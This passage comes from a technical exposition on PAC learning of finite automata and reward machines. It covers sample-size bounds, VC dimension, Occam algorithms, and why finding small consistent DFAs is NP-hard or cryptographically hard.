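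Most of the duplicates for n = 4 and k = 3 come from renaming. The three states other than the start state can swap names in 3! = 6 ways, so dividing by 6 leaves about 44.7 million automata. Removing those with unreachable states leaves 34.0 million. Of these, 26.6 million are minimal, meaning that no smaller DFA accepts the same traces. This last step removes a smaller share of larger automata. Bassino, David and Sportiello proved in *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2012) that, among DFAs without unreachable states, the share that are minimal approaches 100% as n grows if there are three or more events, and about 85% if there are two.

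Exact counts of distinct automata exist only for very small sizes, but we can allow for renamed states by dividing the total by (n − 1)!. With ten states, five events and ε = δ = 5%, this reduces the sample size from 2,502 episodes to 2,246.

### Reward machines

A reward machine has no accepting states, but each entry in its table contains a reward as well as a next state. Xu and colleagues describe it as a special case of a Mealy machine, an automaton that outputs a symbol on every transition. With r possible rewards, there are nr choices for each entry, and so

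(nr)^(kn)

machines. For four states, three events and the rewards 0 and 1, that is 8^12 = 2^36, and ε = δ = 5% takes 559 episodes. The coffee machine that continues after the delivery also needs the reward −1, which raises the number to 657. The designer has to fix the possible rewards before collecting the data. If any real number could be a reward, the class would be infinite and this count wouldn't apply.

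Knowing how the rewards arise can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the machine is built from a DFA using the construction Xu and colleagues describe, the accepting states determine every reward, so there are again at most 2^28 machines, and 449 episodes are enough.

The next table compares the two kinds of automaton, without correcting for duplicates. It uses δ = 5% and two reward values.

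| States n | Events k | DFA, ε = 5% | DFA, ε = 1% | Reward machine, ε = 5% | Reward machine, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 1,497 | 383 | 1,913 |
| 4 | 3 | 449 | 2,241 | 559 | 2,795 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,581 | 7,901 | 1,858 | 9,287 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,502 | 12,506 | 3,056 | 15,279 |
| 20 | 5 | 6,329 | 31,644 | 7,438 | 37,189 |

None of these formulas depends on the length of the traces. A four-state DFA over three events has twelve table entries whether an episode lasts five steps or five thousand, and the proof uses only the probability that an automaton gets an episode wrong. But a 5% error limit is stricter for longer episodes, because a reward machine gets an episode wrong if any of its rewards is wrong. If it made independent mistakes on one step in a thousand, it would get 63% of thousand-step episodes wrong.

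Trace length also matters when a designer wants to recover the target itself, because two different automata may label all very short traces the same way. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that a learner can identify an n-state DFA from labelled traces of length up to 2n − 2. For the coffee automaton, that maximum length is six.

### Events built from propositions

So far, each step has produced one of k symbols. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use propositions, which are statements such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" that are true or false at each step. The symbol for a step is the set of propositions that are true at that step. With p propositions there are 2^p such sets, so k = 2^p.

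The number of episodes needed grows quickly with the number of propositions. Five propositions make 32 symbols, so a four-state machine with two reward values has 8^128 = 2^384 possible tables. For ε = δ = 5%, learning the machine takes about 5,400 episodes, compared with 559 for three symbols. The office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight propositions, for the coffee, the mail, the office, the decorations and four marked locations. These make 256 symbols, which raises the number of episodes to 42,647.

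But most of those symbols never occur. If no cell has two marks, at most one proposition can be true at a time, so only nine symbols are possible, one for each of the eight propositions and one for an unmarked cell. A designer who knows this from the floor plan can set k = 9 and needs only 1,558 episodes.

### Restricting the guards

Designers usually draw an edge between two states and label it with a formula, called a *guard*, such as "office and not decoration", rather than write out a table with 256 columns by hand. Guards reduce the number of possible tables only if the allowed formulas are limited, because every table is still possible when any formula can be a guard.

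*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner with such a limit, developed by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. Each edge's guard is a single conjunction that requires some propositions to be true and others to be false, and the designer limits the number of edges between each pair of states. If no guard is true, the machine stays in its current state. It has one accepting state and one rejecting state, both without outgoing edges. The reward is 1 on entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise.

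With four states, an edge can leave either of two states and lead to any of three others, which makes six places for an edge. Suppose each place may have at most one. A conjunction can require each proposition to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3^p possible guards. Including the option of no edge, the number of machines is at most

(3^p + 1)^6.

With ε = δ = 5% and eight propositions, these machines need 1,115 episodes, while unrestricted tables with the same two final states would need 14,256. With five propositions, the figures are 720 and 1,835. The gap widens with the number of propositions, p, because the logarithm of the number of guards grows in proportion to p, while the size of an unrestricted table grows in proportion to 2^p.

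The coffee-and-vase machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues fits within this limit, but other tasks don't. One task in Ardon and colleagues' *FORM* includes visiting any blue checkpoint, which takes two edges between the same pair of states when there are two blue checkpoints. Allowing two edges between every pair of states raises the number of episodes from 1,115 to 2,170. *FORM* avoids the extra edges by writing guards in first-order logic, where "some blue checkpoint" is a single condition however many there are.

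A designer can also restrict the automaton's structure. *Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) builds automata from small components arranged in a sequence, where each component reads the events as well as the outputs of the components before it. In the paper's example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world uses a factory to build a bridge. The agent first needs either steel or all three of wood, iron and fire.

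Five components with two states each are enough for this task. Four record which materials the agent has, and the fifth records whether it has used the factory with the right materials. Each of the first four switches on when some conjunction of the five events is true, which gives 2^5 choices. The fifth also reads the other four components' outputs and switches on when either of two conjunctions over its nine inputs is true, which gives at most 2^18 choices. Specifying one automaton in this class therefore takes at most 4 × 5 + 18 = 38 bits, or 587 episodes for ε = δ = 5%. Written as a single DFA over six symbols (the five events and a blank), the task needs nine states and 2,558 episodes.

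The advantage grows with the number of subtasks. For this family of tasks, Ronca and colleagues show that the sample size grows at most with the square of that number, while the number of states in the equivalent single automaton grows exponentially. They leave algorithms for learning cascades to future work.

### The VC dimension of automata

These sample sizes are sufficient but may be larger than necessary. How much larger depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of traces the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension can't exceed log₂ of the number of distinct languages, so it is at most 24 for DFAs with up to four states over three events.

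For larger automata, Ishigami and Tani (1993), in *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States*, found the growth rate. With a fixed number of events k, at least two, the VC dimension of DFAs with up to n states is

(k − 1 + o(1)) n log₂ n,

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The upper half of this result comes from counting. The logarithm of n^(kn) is kn log₂ n, and dividing by (n − 1)! to allow for renaming removes about n log₂ n.

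For the lower half, one has to find that many traces and show that DFAs can label them in every way. Ishigami and Tani (1994), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*, give a construction with two groups of states:

1. Most of the states form a tree, in which a different sequence of symbols leads to the end of each branch.
2. The remaining states, about n/log₂ n of them, each store a short string of nearly log₂ n bits. Reading one particular symbol, say c, moves to the state for the rest of the string, and a state is accepting if its current bit is 1.
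3. A transition from the end of a branch can lead to any of the stored strings. The choice fixes the labels of the traces that follow this branch, take this transition and then repeat c zero times, once, twice and so on.

The tree uses about n of the kn table entries. This leaves about (k − 1)n free entries, each of which sets nearly log₂ n labels.

Ishigami and Tani found that the VC dimension is only about n when the order of events never matters. This result doesn't apply to the coffee task, because the agent has to get the coffee before it goes to the office.

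Nondeterministic automata have a higher VC dimension than DFAs with the same number of states. They can have several next states for the same state and symbol, and they accept a trace if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Each of the n states can independently be a next state or not, so a table entry holds n bits instead of log₂ n. Ishigami and Tani proved that the VC dimension is between (k − 1)n² and kn² for large enough n. With ten states and five events, these bounds are 400 and 500, compared with at most 157 for DFAs. Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues showed in *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length* (2021) that the VC dimension still grows on the order of n² with two events, even when all the traces have the same, suitably chosen length.

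A nondeterministic automaton can still need a smaller sample than an equivalent DFA if it has far fewer states. Domaratzki and colleagues construct n-state nondeterministic automata over two events for which the smallest equivalent DFA has 2^n states. For n = 10 and ε = δ = 5%, the sample size is 2,972 when counting 10-state nondeterministic automata and 298,169 when counting 1,024-state DFAs.

### How close the count is to the worst case

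Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that for any class with VC dimension d of at least 2, a PAC learner needs at least

(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, and neither does choosing hypotheses from outside the class.

Their proof uses a deliberately difficult distribution over d traces that the class can label in every way. One trace has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. In a sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) episodes, the expected number of draws from the rare traces is (d − 1)/4, so there is a good chance that at least half of them never appear. If the target's labels for the rare traces are chosen by coin toss, the learner can only guess the missing labels and gets half of them wrong on average. These mistakes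 alone give an expected error of at least 2ε. If the learner labels the common trace correctly, the error can't exceed 8ε, so it must exceed ε more than one time in seven to have an average this high.

For large n, the lower bound for DFAs is about (k − 1)n log₂ n / (32ε), while the counting bound is about 0.69 kn log₂ n / ε. With three events, the counting bound is about 33 times as large. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raised the constant in the lower bound by a factor of 8/3, which reduces the ratio to about 12. The ratio doesn't grow with n or the required accuracy, so for worst-case distributions a better learner or proof can lower the counting bound by at most a constant factor. The general upper bound based on VC dimension is looser here because it has an extra factor of ln(1/ε).

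A particular distribution may need far fewer episodes. For ε = 5%, the difficult distribution produces one trace 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over traces with arbitrary labels. For automata, those labels could depend on exactly how many times the agent picked up coffee in a row. An agent walking around an office is unlikely to produce such traces, and few designers would want a task that depends on that count.

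Suppose instead that the agent produces only the six traces from the original coffee sample (c, o, oo, dc, co and oco), each with probability 1/6. Once all six have appeared, every automaton consistent with them, including the three-state rival, labels every future episode correctly. The probability that some trace is still missing after m episodes is at most 6 × (5/6)^m, which falls below 5% at m = 27, so 27 episodes are enough instead of 449.

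A designer who doesn't know the distribution can't tell in advance that 27 episodes will be enough, but they can stop after 27 and test the resulting automaton on 60 fresh episodes. If it labels all 60 correctly, the test-set bound gives the same 5% error at the same 95% confidence, with 87 episodes in total.

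## How much larger than the smallest automaton the output may be

The sample sizes so far assume that the learner returns an automaton with no more states than the target. But the theorem requires only a limit on the output's size, set in advance. With a looser limit, the learner needs more episodes.

### The price of extra states

Suppose the target has four states and three events, as in the coffee task, but the learner may return up to 16 states. The class H then contains up to 16^48 × 2^16 = 2^208 DFAs instead of 2^28. With ε = δ = 5%, the learner needs 2,944 episodes instead of 449, about six and a half times as many.

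| States the learner may return | Bits to name a DFA | Episodes (DFA) | Episodes (reward machine, two rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 449 | 559 |
| 8 | 80 | 1,169 | 1,391 |
| 16 | 208 | 2,944 | 3,388 |
| 64 | 1,216 | 16,918 | 18,692 |

The four-state target is consistent with the sample, so opt is at most four. The row for 16 states therefore applies to any learner that never returns more than opt² states.

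### Letting the output grow with the data

The limit may also rise with the number of episodes. Kearns and Vazirani, in their chapter *Occam's Razor*, define an *Occam algorithm* as one that always returns a consistent hypothesis of size at most

(n · size(f))^α · m^β,

for some constants α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. In this formula n is the maximum length of a trace, not a number of states. Size is in bits, and size(f) is the length of the target's shortest description. The algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, m and size(f). The 1987 definition is almost the same but leaves out n, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out. They describe a learner that always finds the smallest consistent hypothesis as the special case with α = 1 and β = 0.

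This definition requires the algorithm to stay within the limit on every sample that some target could have labelled, however the sample was collected. Probability matters only when we ask how well the output predicts.

To find the sample size, let p stand for (n · size(f))^α. If no description is the beginning of another, at most 2^b automata have descriptions of b bits or fewer, so the algorithm has at most 2^(p·m^β) possible outputs. The finite-class bound then requires

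εm ≥ p · m^β · ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

Now m appears on both sides. The inequality holds if each term on the right is at most half of εm, which gives two conditions:

m ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and m ≥ ((2 ln 2) · p/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

The exponent in the second condition comes from dividing both sides by m^β, which leaves m^(1−β) on the left. Li and colleagues give the same formula for the length-based theorem.

The second condition is usually the stricter one, and it requires many more episodes as β approaches 1. With p = 32, the number of bits in the four-state coffee automaton, and ε = 5%, it requires 888 episodes for β = 0, about 787,000 for β = 1/2, about 700 million for β = 2/3, and a 30-digit number for β = 0.9. Splitting the inequality into halves inflates these numbers (solving it exactly for β = 1/2 and δ = 5% gives about 197,000), but it doesn't change the exponent.

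Each new episode also allows a longer hypothesis, so the bound on the error shrinks more slowly when β is larger. With m episodes, the bound is roughly p · m^β · ln 2 divided by m, which is proportional to m^(β−1). Halving it takes twice as many episodes when β = 0, four times as many when β = 1/2, and 1,024 times as many when β = 0.9. When β = 1, adding episodes doesn't reduce the bound.

The theorem holds for any β below 1, which permits some very large automata. Suppose a learner in the coffee task may return an automaton with up to 4√m states after m episodes. After 5.02 million episodes, its output could have almost 9,000 states, although four are enough, and its error would still be at most 5% with 95% confidence.

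The theorem requires β < 1, but the prefix tree has β = 1. For any m distinct traces, the 2^m ways of labelling them give 2^m different trees, so no code can describe every one of these trees in fewer than m bits. The bound on the error therefore never falls below the 69% calculated earlier for one bit per episode. The tree may still predict well, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting it.

### Counting episodes or counting symbols

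For automata, there are two common ways to write the size limit. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), give both. In each, the left-hand side is the number of bits needed to write the output down, and opt is a number of states:

output size ≤ opt^α · m^β

output size ≤ opt^α · N^β

N is the total length of all the traces in the sample. Both limits use opt instead of the size of the target, but this makes little difference. The algorithm sees only the sample, and the smallest consistent automaton could have been the target that labelled it, so a guarantee that holds for every possible target also holds for that automaton.

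The limit based on m works for traces of any length. The limit based on N implies learnability only if the traces are *polynomially length bounded*, meaning that no possible trace is longer than a fixed polynomial in the size of the target. In that case N is at most m times this polynomial, which can be absorbed into the factor that depends on the target, leaving m^β as before.

Without a bound on length, the condition on N may be too easy to meet. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 episodes of a million steps each, with a symbol at every step. Then N is a billion, and with β = 1/2 the factor N^β is about 31,600. An output of 31,600 bits can store all 1,000 labels without compressing them. With the same β, the factor m^β is only about 32. Kearns and Vazirani's definition includes the length n explicitly, so it allows long traces but requires more episodes for them.

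Whether the limit is in bits or in states matters less. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) defines Occam algorithms for DFAs by the number of states. Writing down a DFA with S states takes about kS log₂ S bits, and a slightly larger β makes up for the logarithm.

### From a learner back to an Occam algorithm

The theorem shows that an efficient Occam algorithm is an efficient PAC learner. *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (Board and Pitt, 1992) proves the converse for many classes, including DFAs over a fixed alphabet. If an efficient algorithm PAC-learns such a class, then the class has an efficient Occam algorithm, possibly a randomised one.

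A program runs the learner on the sample itself. Whenever the learner needs a fresh episode, the program picks one of the m recorded episodes at random, each with probability 1/m. Both this distribution and the target are valid, so the PAC guarantee applies. Under this distribution, an error of at most ε means at most εm mistakes on the sample.

Blumer and colleagues used an older version of this construction in their 1989 paper, setting ε = 1/(m + 1). A single mistake would give an error of at least 1/m, which is more than ε, so with the required probability the hypothesis is consistent with the entire sample. However, the learner's running time and output length may both grow as a power of 1/ε. If that power is 2, a sample of a million episodes could lead to an output of about 10^12 bits, which would not compress the sample.

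Board and Pitt chose a larger ε and corrected the remaining mistakes afterwards. Suppose the learner's output has at most q · (1/ε)^t bits, where q depends on the target's size, the trace length and δ, but not on ε. The construction has three steps:

1. Run the learner on random draws from the sample, with ε = m^(−1/(t+1)).
2. Test the resulting automaton on all m episodes and list those it gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, there are at most εm = m^(t/(t+1)) of them.
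3. Change the automaton so that it gives the recorded label on each listed episode and is otherwise the same as before.

With this choice of ε, the learner's output has at most q · m^(t/(t+1)) bits, so the output and the list of mistakes grow with the same power of m, which is below 1. For t = 2 and a million episodes, ε is 1%, so the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes and outputs at most 10,000q bits.

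### Exception lists

The third step works only if the class is *closed under exception lists*. This means an efficient algorithm can take any hypothesis and any finite list of exceptions and return a hypothesis in the same class that differs from the original on exactly those exceptions.

For DFAs, one can build a prefix tree of the exceptions and put it in front of the original automaton. The new automaton starts at the root of the tree and follows it as long as the trace matches the beginning of some exception. When the trace leaves the tree, the new automaton moves to the state that the original would have reached by then. Each state in the tree accepts or rejects as the original would, except that a state at the end of an exception does the opposite.

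Suppose we correct the three-state rival, which ignores broken vases, for the exception cdo. The tree has four states, for the empty trace, c, cd and cdo, so the corrected automaton has seven. It rejects cdo but still accepts dco and cdoo. The correction makes the automaton consistent with one more episode, but it still ignores broken vases on every other trace. Board and Pitt's construction can include up to εm such corrections because the theorem depends only on the total size.

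The correction must also be small. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, the length-based converse requires *strong* closure under exception lists, while the version based on VC dimension requires only ordinary closure. The tree adds at most n states per exception, plus a root, so its size grows in proportion to the number of exceptions. The same kind of tree can correct a reward machine if its transitions carry the recorded rewards.

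Some classes have no such method. Li and colleagues give the example of threshold circuits, which are networks of units that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. For these they replace exception lists with a majority vote among three hypotheses. With 10,000 distinct episodes, their method works as follows:

1. The learner runs on the sample with ε = 0.5%, which leaves at most 50 mistakes.
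2. It runs again on a distribution that gives each of those 50 episodes a probability of 0.5%. An error below 0.5% now requires it to get all 50 right, and it gets fewer than 100 of the others wrong.
3. It runs a third time on only the episodes from either list of mistakes. There are fewer than 150 of them, so each has a probability above 0.5%, and the learner must get them all right.

At least two of the three hypotheses are then correct on every episode. This method requires the learner's sample size to grow more slowly than 1/ε², since otherwise the three runs could use too many examples for the result to count as compression. It also works for DFAs, because a single DFA can track the states of three others and accept when at least two of them accept, although it may need as many states as the product of their state counts.

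### The dependence on δ

Board and Pitt's Occam algorithm takes the target's size and δ as inputs, and the limit on its output's size may grow with 1/δ. In the original 1987 and 1989 definitions, the algorithm receives only the sample, and the size limit doesn't depend on δ. Keinath-Esmail observes that later work had relied on the equivalence although nobody had proved that this difference didn't matter.

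Keinath-Esmail's solution replaces both inputs with a single number y, which the algorithm calculates from the sample. Let T(ε, n, y) be a polynomial bound on the learner's running time when it assumes a target of size y and a failure probability of 1/y. The algorithm chooses y so that T(ε, n, y) is at most m but T(ε, n, 2y) is more than m. A larger sample therefore gives a larger y. Once m reaches T(ε, n, 2(size(f) + 1/δ)), y is at least size(f) + 1/δ. The learner then assumes a target at least as large as the real one and a failure probability no higher than the designer wants.

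Keinath-Esmail then repeats Board and Pitt's construction and obtains a size limit that doesn't contain δ. The proof is for the version based on VC dimension, and the paper states that the same method works for description length.

One step of the proof seems insufficiently justified. It replaces a bound in terms of y with one in terms of the target's size, on the grounds that the two are polynomially related. But y keeps growing as more episodes come in, even if the target stays the same.

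The same conclusion is simpler to reach for randomised algorithms. The program has the whole sample, so it can count the learner's mistakes. It can run the learner with δ = 1/2, check whether there are at most εm mistakes, and try again if there are more. The probability that ten attempts all fail is below one in a thousand. A designer who wants more confidence needs more attempts, but not a larger automaton. If the target's size is unknown, the program can try sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, stopping any run that takes too long.

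### Learning and compression as one problem

By the theorem and its converse, an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn DFAs, with a DFA as its output, if and only if an efficient algorithm can compress any labelled sample into a DFA within the Occam limit. A proof that no efficient algorithm can compress every sample this much therefore also rules out such learning, and Chalermsook and colleagues use Board and Pitt's result to argue this way.

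The equivalence preserves polynomial running time but not practical efficiency. Suppose a designer turns a learner into an Occam algorithm with β = t/(t + 1) and then applies the sample bound above. The exponent 1/(1 − β) is t + 1, so for t = 2 the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, even if the original learner needed only about 1/ε.

The converse also depends on two parts of the definition of learning. First, the learner must output a DFA, since one that predicts labels with some other kind of program may not yield a small automaton. Second, the learner must succeed on every distribution, because the construction may run it on a sample chosen to be difficult. A learner that works only on the kinds of traces agents usually produce could exist even if no efficient algorithm can compress every sample.

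## Why finding a small consistent automaton is computationally hard

Learning a ten-state DFA over five events takes 2,502 episodes for ε = δ = 5%, a modest number for a simulated agent. But the Occam theorem gives no method for finding a small automaton consistent with those episodes. Exhaustive search is impractical because there are up to 10^50 × 2^10, or about 10^53, DFAs of this size, and a program that tested a million per second would need about 3 × 10^39 years to try them all.

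Fast algorithms can turn any DFA into the smallest one that accepts exactly the same traces. Applied to the prefix tree for the six coffee episodes, such an algorithm merges the state for c with the one for oc, and co with oco, which reduces the tree from seven states to five. But the smallest consistent automaton has only three states, because it may also accept traces outside the sample, such as cco. Pitt and Warmuth explain that the hard part is finding a set of traces that includes the accepted episodes, excludes the rejected ones and has a small DFA.

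### NP-hardness

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given sample has a consistent DFA with at most s states is in NP, because a program can check a proposed DFA by running it on every trace. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven.

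In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding a smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for samples that contain every trace up to some length. Dana Angluin showed the same year as Gold that the problem is NP-hard if even a small fraction of those traces is missing.

Both 1978 papers are about Mealy machines, in which the output on the last transition serves as the label of the trace, so their results apply more directly to reward machines than to DFAs. A Mealy machine can need fewer states than a DFA that gives the same labels, so the proofs don't carry over automatically. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found errors in two published attempts to adapt Gold's proof to DFAs with a two-symbol alphabet. Both attempts encode a logical formula as a sample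 that should have a small enough consistent DFA only if the formula has a solution. For one attempt, Lingg and colleagues found a formula with no solution whose sample still has a consistent DFA within the size limit of 12 states. They also gave a correct proof that the problem is NP-complete for two symbols.

### Turning a graph into a sample

In 2020, Chenyi Zhang published a simpler proof that uses graph colouring. Dumitru and colleagues restate it with a small change. A graph consists of vertices and edges that connect pairs of them. A colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether K colours are enough for a given graph is an NP-complete problem.

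Take a graph with vertices A, B, C and D, in which A, B and C are all connected to each other and D is connected only to C. The event alphabet has a symbol for each vertex (A, B, C, D) and for each edge (ab, ac, bc, cd). The sample is:

| Label | Traces |
|---|---|
| Accept | the empty trace; A ab; A ac; B bc; C cd |
| Reject | A; B; C; D; B ab; C ac; C bc; D cd |

Each edge symbol appears in two traces, once after each of its endpoints. The trace that starts with the alphabetically earlier endpoint is a positive example in the sample, and the other is a negative example.

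Given a colouring with K colours, we can build a consistent DFA with K + 1 states: an accepting start state and one rejecting state for each colour. Each vertex symbol leads from the start state to the state for that vertex's colour. Each edge symbol leads from the state for its earlier endpoint's colour back to the start state, and from the state for its later endpoint's colour to itself. These two rules never conflict, because the endpoints have different colours.

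In the example, A and D can be red, B blue and C green. This gives the following four-state DFA, where a dash marks an entry that the sample doesn't use and that we can fill in any way we like:

| State | A | B | C | D | ab | ac | bc | cd | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | red | blue | green | red | – | – | – | – | yes |
| red | – | – | – | – | start | start | – | red | no |
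| blue | – | – | – | – | blue | – | start | – | no |
| green | – | – | – | – | – | green | green | start | no |

Conversely, suppose some DFA with K + 1 states is consistent with the sample. Its start state accepts, because the empty trace is labelled "accept", so at most K states reject. Every single-vertex trace is labelled "reject", so each vertex symbol leads from the start state to a rejecting state. Colour each vertex according to that state. If the adjacent vertices A and B had the same colour, the traces A ab and B ab would end in the same state, but the first is labelled "accept" and the second "reject". The same holds for every other edge, so this is a valid colouring with at most K colours.

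A graph therefore has a colouring with K colours exactly when its sample has a consistent DFA with K + 1 states. The triangle formed by A, B and C needs three colours, so opt is 4 for this sample. The sample contains one trace per vertex, two per edge and the empty trace, so it is quick to write down. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest consistent DFA would therefore give a fast algorithm for graph colouring, and so for every problem in NP.

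### Settling for an automaton that isn't the smallest

Finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard, but this doesn't rule out efficient PAC learning. A polynomial-time algorithm would still be an efficient PAC learner if it always found a consistent automaton with at most, say, opt² states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest one.

In the late 1980s, Ming Li and Umesh Vazirani proved the first result about approximation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent automaton with fewer than 9/8 × opt states. This did not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always stays within 2 × opt, which would have been good enough for learning.

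Pitt and Warmuth proved that, for any constant k, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than opt^k states unless P = NP, where opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. The result holds for an alphabet of two symbols, and also if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton, a regular expression or a regular grammar, any of which can be much smaller than an equivalent DFA.

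Their proof creates a large gap between two kinds of sample. It starts from a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of groups of three, in which exactly one member of each group must be true. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. In the version of the proof for k = 2, they choose an odd number p and build a sample with two properties:

- If the puzzle has a solution, some DFA with at most pn states is consistent with the sample.
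- If it has no solution, every consistent automaton has at least p² states.

For n = 10 and p = 1,001, np is 10,010 and p² is 1,002,001, just over 100 times as large. An algorithm that always stayed within 100 times opt would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. The general proof widens the gap by replacing p² with p^k.

However, an Occam algorithm's output may also grow with the sample, up to opt^α · N^β for any constant α and any β below 1, where N is the total length of the traces. Pitt and Warmuth exclude only some of these combinations:

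- any α, if β = 0
- α = 1, if β is below 1/14
- α between 1 and 2, if β is below (2 − α)/14

For a sample with a million symbols, N^(1/14) is only about 2.7. An algorithm that always stayed within opt · √N was still possible and would have been enough to learn DFAs from traces of bounded length.

The result also doesn't rule out learners that output something other than an automaton. The DFAs in the proof are essentially counters, for which the order of the symbols doesn't matter. Pitt and Warmuth point out that other kinds of hypothesis can efficiently predict how these DFAs label strings, even though finding a small consistent automaton is hard.

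### Learning as codebreaking

At about the same time, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed that some DFAs are hard to predict with *any* hypothesis computable in polynomial time, including a neural network. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it efficiently. An eavesdropper can therefore make as many training examples as they like by encrypting random messages. In the learning problem, the trace is an encrypted message and the label is one bit of the original. If an efficient learner could predict that bit on fresh traces, the eavesdropper could use it to break the encryption.

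This argument requires that some small automaton can produce the labels, since a learner can't be expected to find a target that doesn't exist. The private key makes this possible because it gives a short description of how to decrypt. Kearns and Valiant also add certain powers of the encrypted message to each example. Anyone could compute these powers, so they don't weaken the encryption, but they make decryption simple enough for a Boolean formula of moderate size. An earlier result of Pitt and Warmuth then extends the hardness from formulas to DFAs that accept only traces of one fixed length.

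An efficient learner for these DFAs could invert the RSA encryption function, factor products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and recognise *quadratic residues* (squares in modular arithmetic). If any one of these tasks is hard, no such learner exists, not even one whose error rate is only slightly below the 50% of random guessing. It follows, under the same assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent hypothesis of size at most opt^α · N^β, for any α ≥ 1 and β < 1. This covers the whole range that Pitt and Warmuth had left open.

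The assumption applies only to ordinary computers, because Peter Shor's factoring algorithm would break RSA on a large enough quantum computer. In *An in-principle super-polynomial quantum advantage for approximating combinatorial optimization problems*, Pirnay, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2022) use Kearns and Valiant's construction to create optimisation problems that ordinary computers can't even approximate efficiently if RSA is secure. A quantum algorithm can read the RSA parameters out of such a problem, recover the private key and use it to find a good approximate solution.

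### No Occam algorithm for DFAs

It remained open whether a weaker assumption would suffice for learners that must output a DFA. Chalermsook and colleagues answered this in 2014 by proving that, for any small constant γ, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that have a consistent DFA with N^γ states from samples whose every consistent DFA has at least N^(1−γ) states, where N is the total number of symbols in the sample. The exponent can't go above 1, because a prefix tree never needs many more than N states.

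Like Zhang's, their reduction starts from graph colouring and uses the fact that the endpoints of an edge must lead to different states. They take a graph with v vertices that needs either very few colours or nearly v, two cases that are NP-hard to tell apart. Before turning the graph into a sample, they multiply it by itself k times. This raises the number of colours to roughly the kth power but leaves an overhead of v^4 in the size of the automaton unchanged.

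For k = 20, ignoring smaller factors, if the graph needs at most v^(1/20) colours, some DFA with v^6 states is consistent with the sample. If it needs at least v^(19/20), every consistent DFA has at least v^19 states. The sample contains N traces, where N is about v^22, so the two sizes are about N^0.27 and N^0.86. As k increases, these exponents move closer to 0 and 1.

An Occam algorithm could tell the two kinds of sample apart by the size of its output. Suppose that γ = 0.1 and that the algorithm's output has at most as many states as the square of the target's number of states times the square root of the number of episodes. On the first kind of sample, the target has N^0.1 states, so the output has at most about N^0.7. The traces are so short that their length adds only a logarithmic factor. On the second kind, every consistent DFA has at least N^0.9 states. The same argument works for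 a different polynomial or a different β below 1 if γ is small enough.

No Occam algorithm for DFAs exists unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes". An efficient PAC learner that outputs DFAs would yield an Occam algorithm, so no such learner exists either unless NP = RP. When the output can be a nondeterministic automaton, Chalermsook and colleagues prove hardness only up to a factor of about √N. They also cite work suggesting that standard reductions from NP-hard problems can't rule out learners that are free to output any kind of hypothesis, so the cryptographic assumption may be hard to avoid for those learners.

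| Result | Assumption | Form of output | What no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold; Angluin (1978) | P ≠ NP | Mealy machine | opt states |
| Li and Vazirani | P ≠ NP | DFA or nondeterministic automaton | fewer than 9/8 · opt states |
| Pitt and Warmuth | P ≠ NP | DFA, nondeterministic automaton, regular expression or regular grammar | fewer than opt^k states, for any k |
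| Kearns and Valiant | RSA or a related problem is hard | anything a program can evaluate in polynomial time | size opt^α · N^β for any β < 1, or an error slightly below 50% |
| Chalermsook and colleagues | NP ≠ RP | DFA | size opt^α · N^β for any β < 1, or PAC learning |

### Labels at every step

Finding the smallest consistent DFA is still NP-hard when step-by-step rewards label every prefix of a trace. Zhang's sample has labels for every prefix, and finding the smallest DFA for it is NP-hard.

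The cryptographic result shows even more directly why the extra labels may not help. Its DFAs accept only traces of one fixed length, so they reject every shorter prefix. The corresponding agent would get a reward of 0 at every step before the last, whatever it did, so the learner would gain no information from the extra labels.

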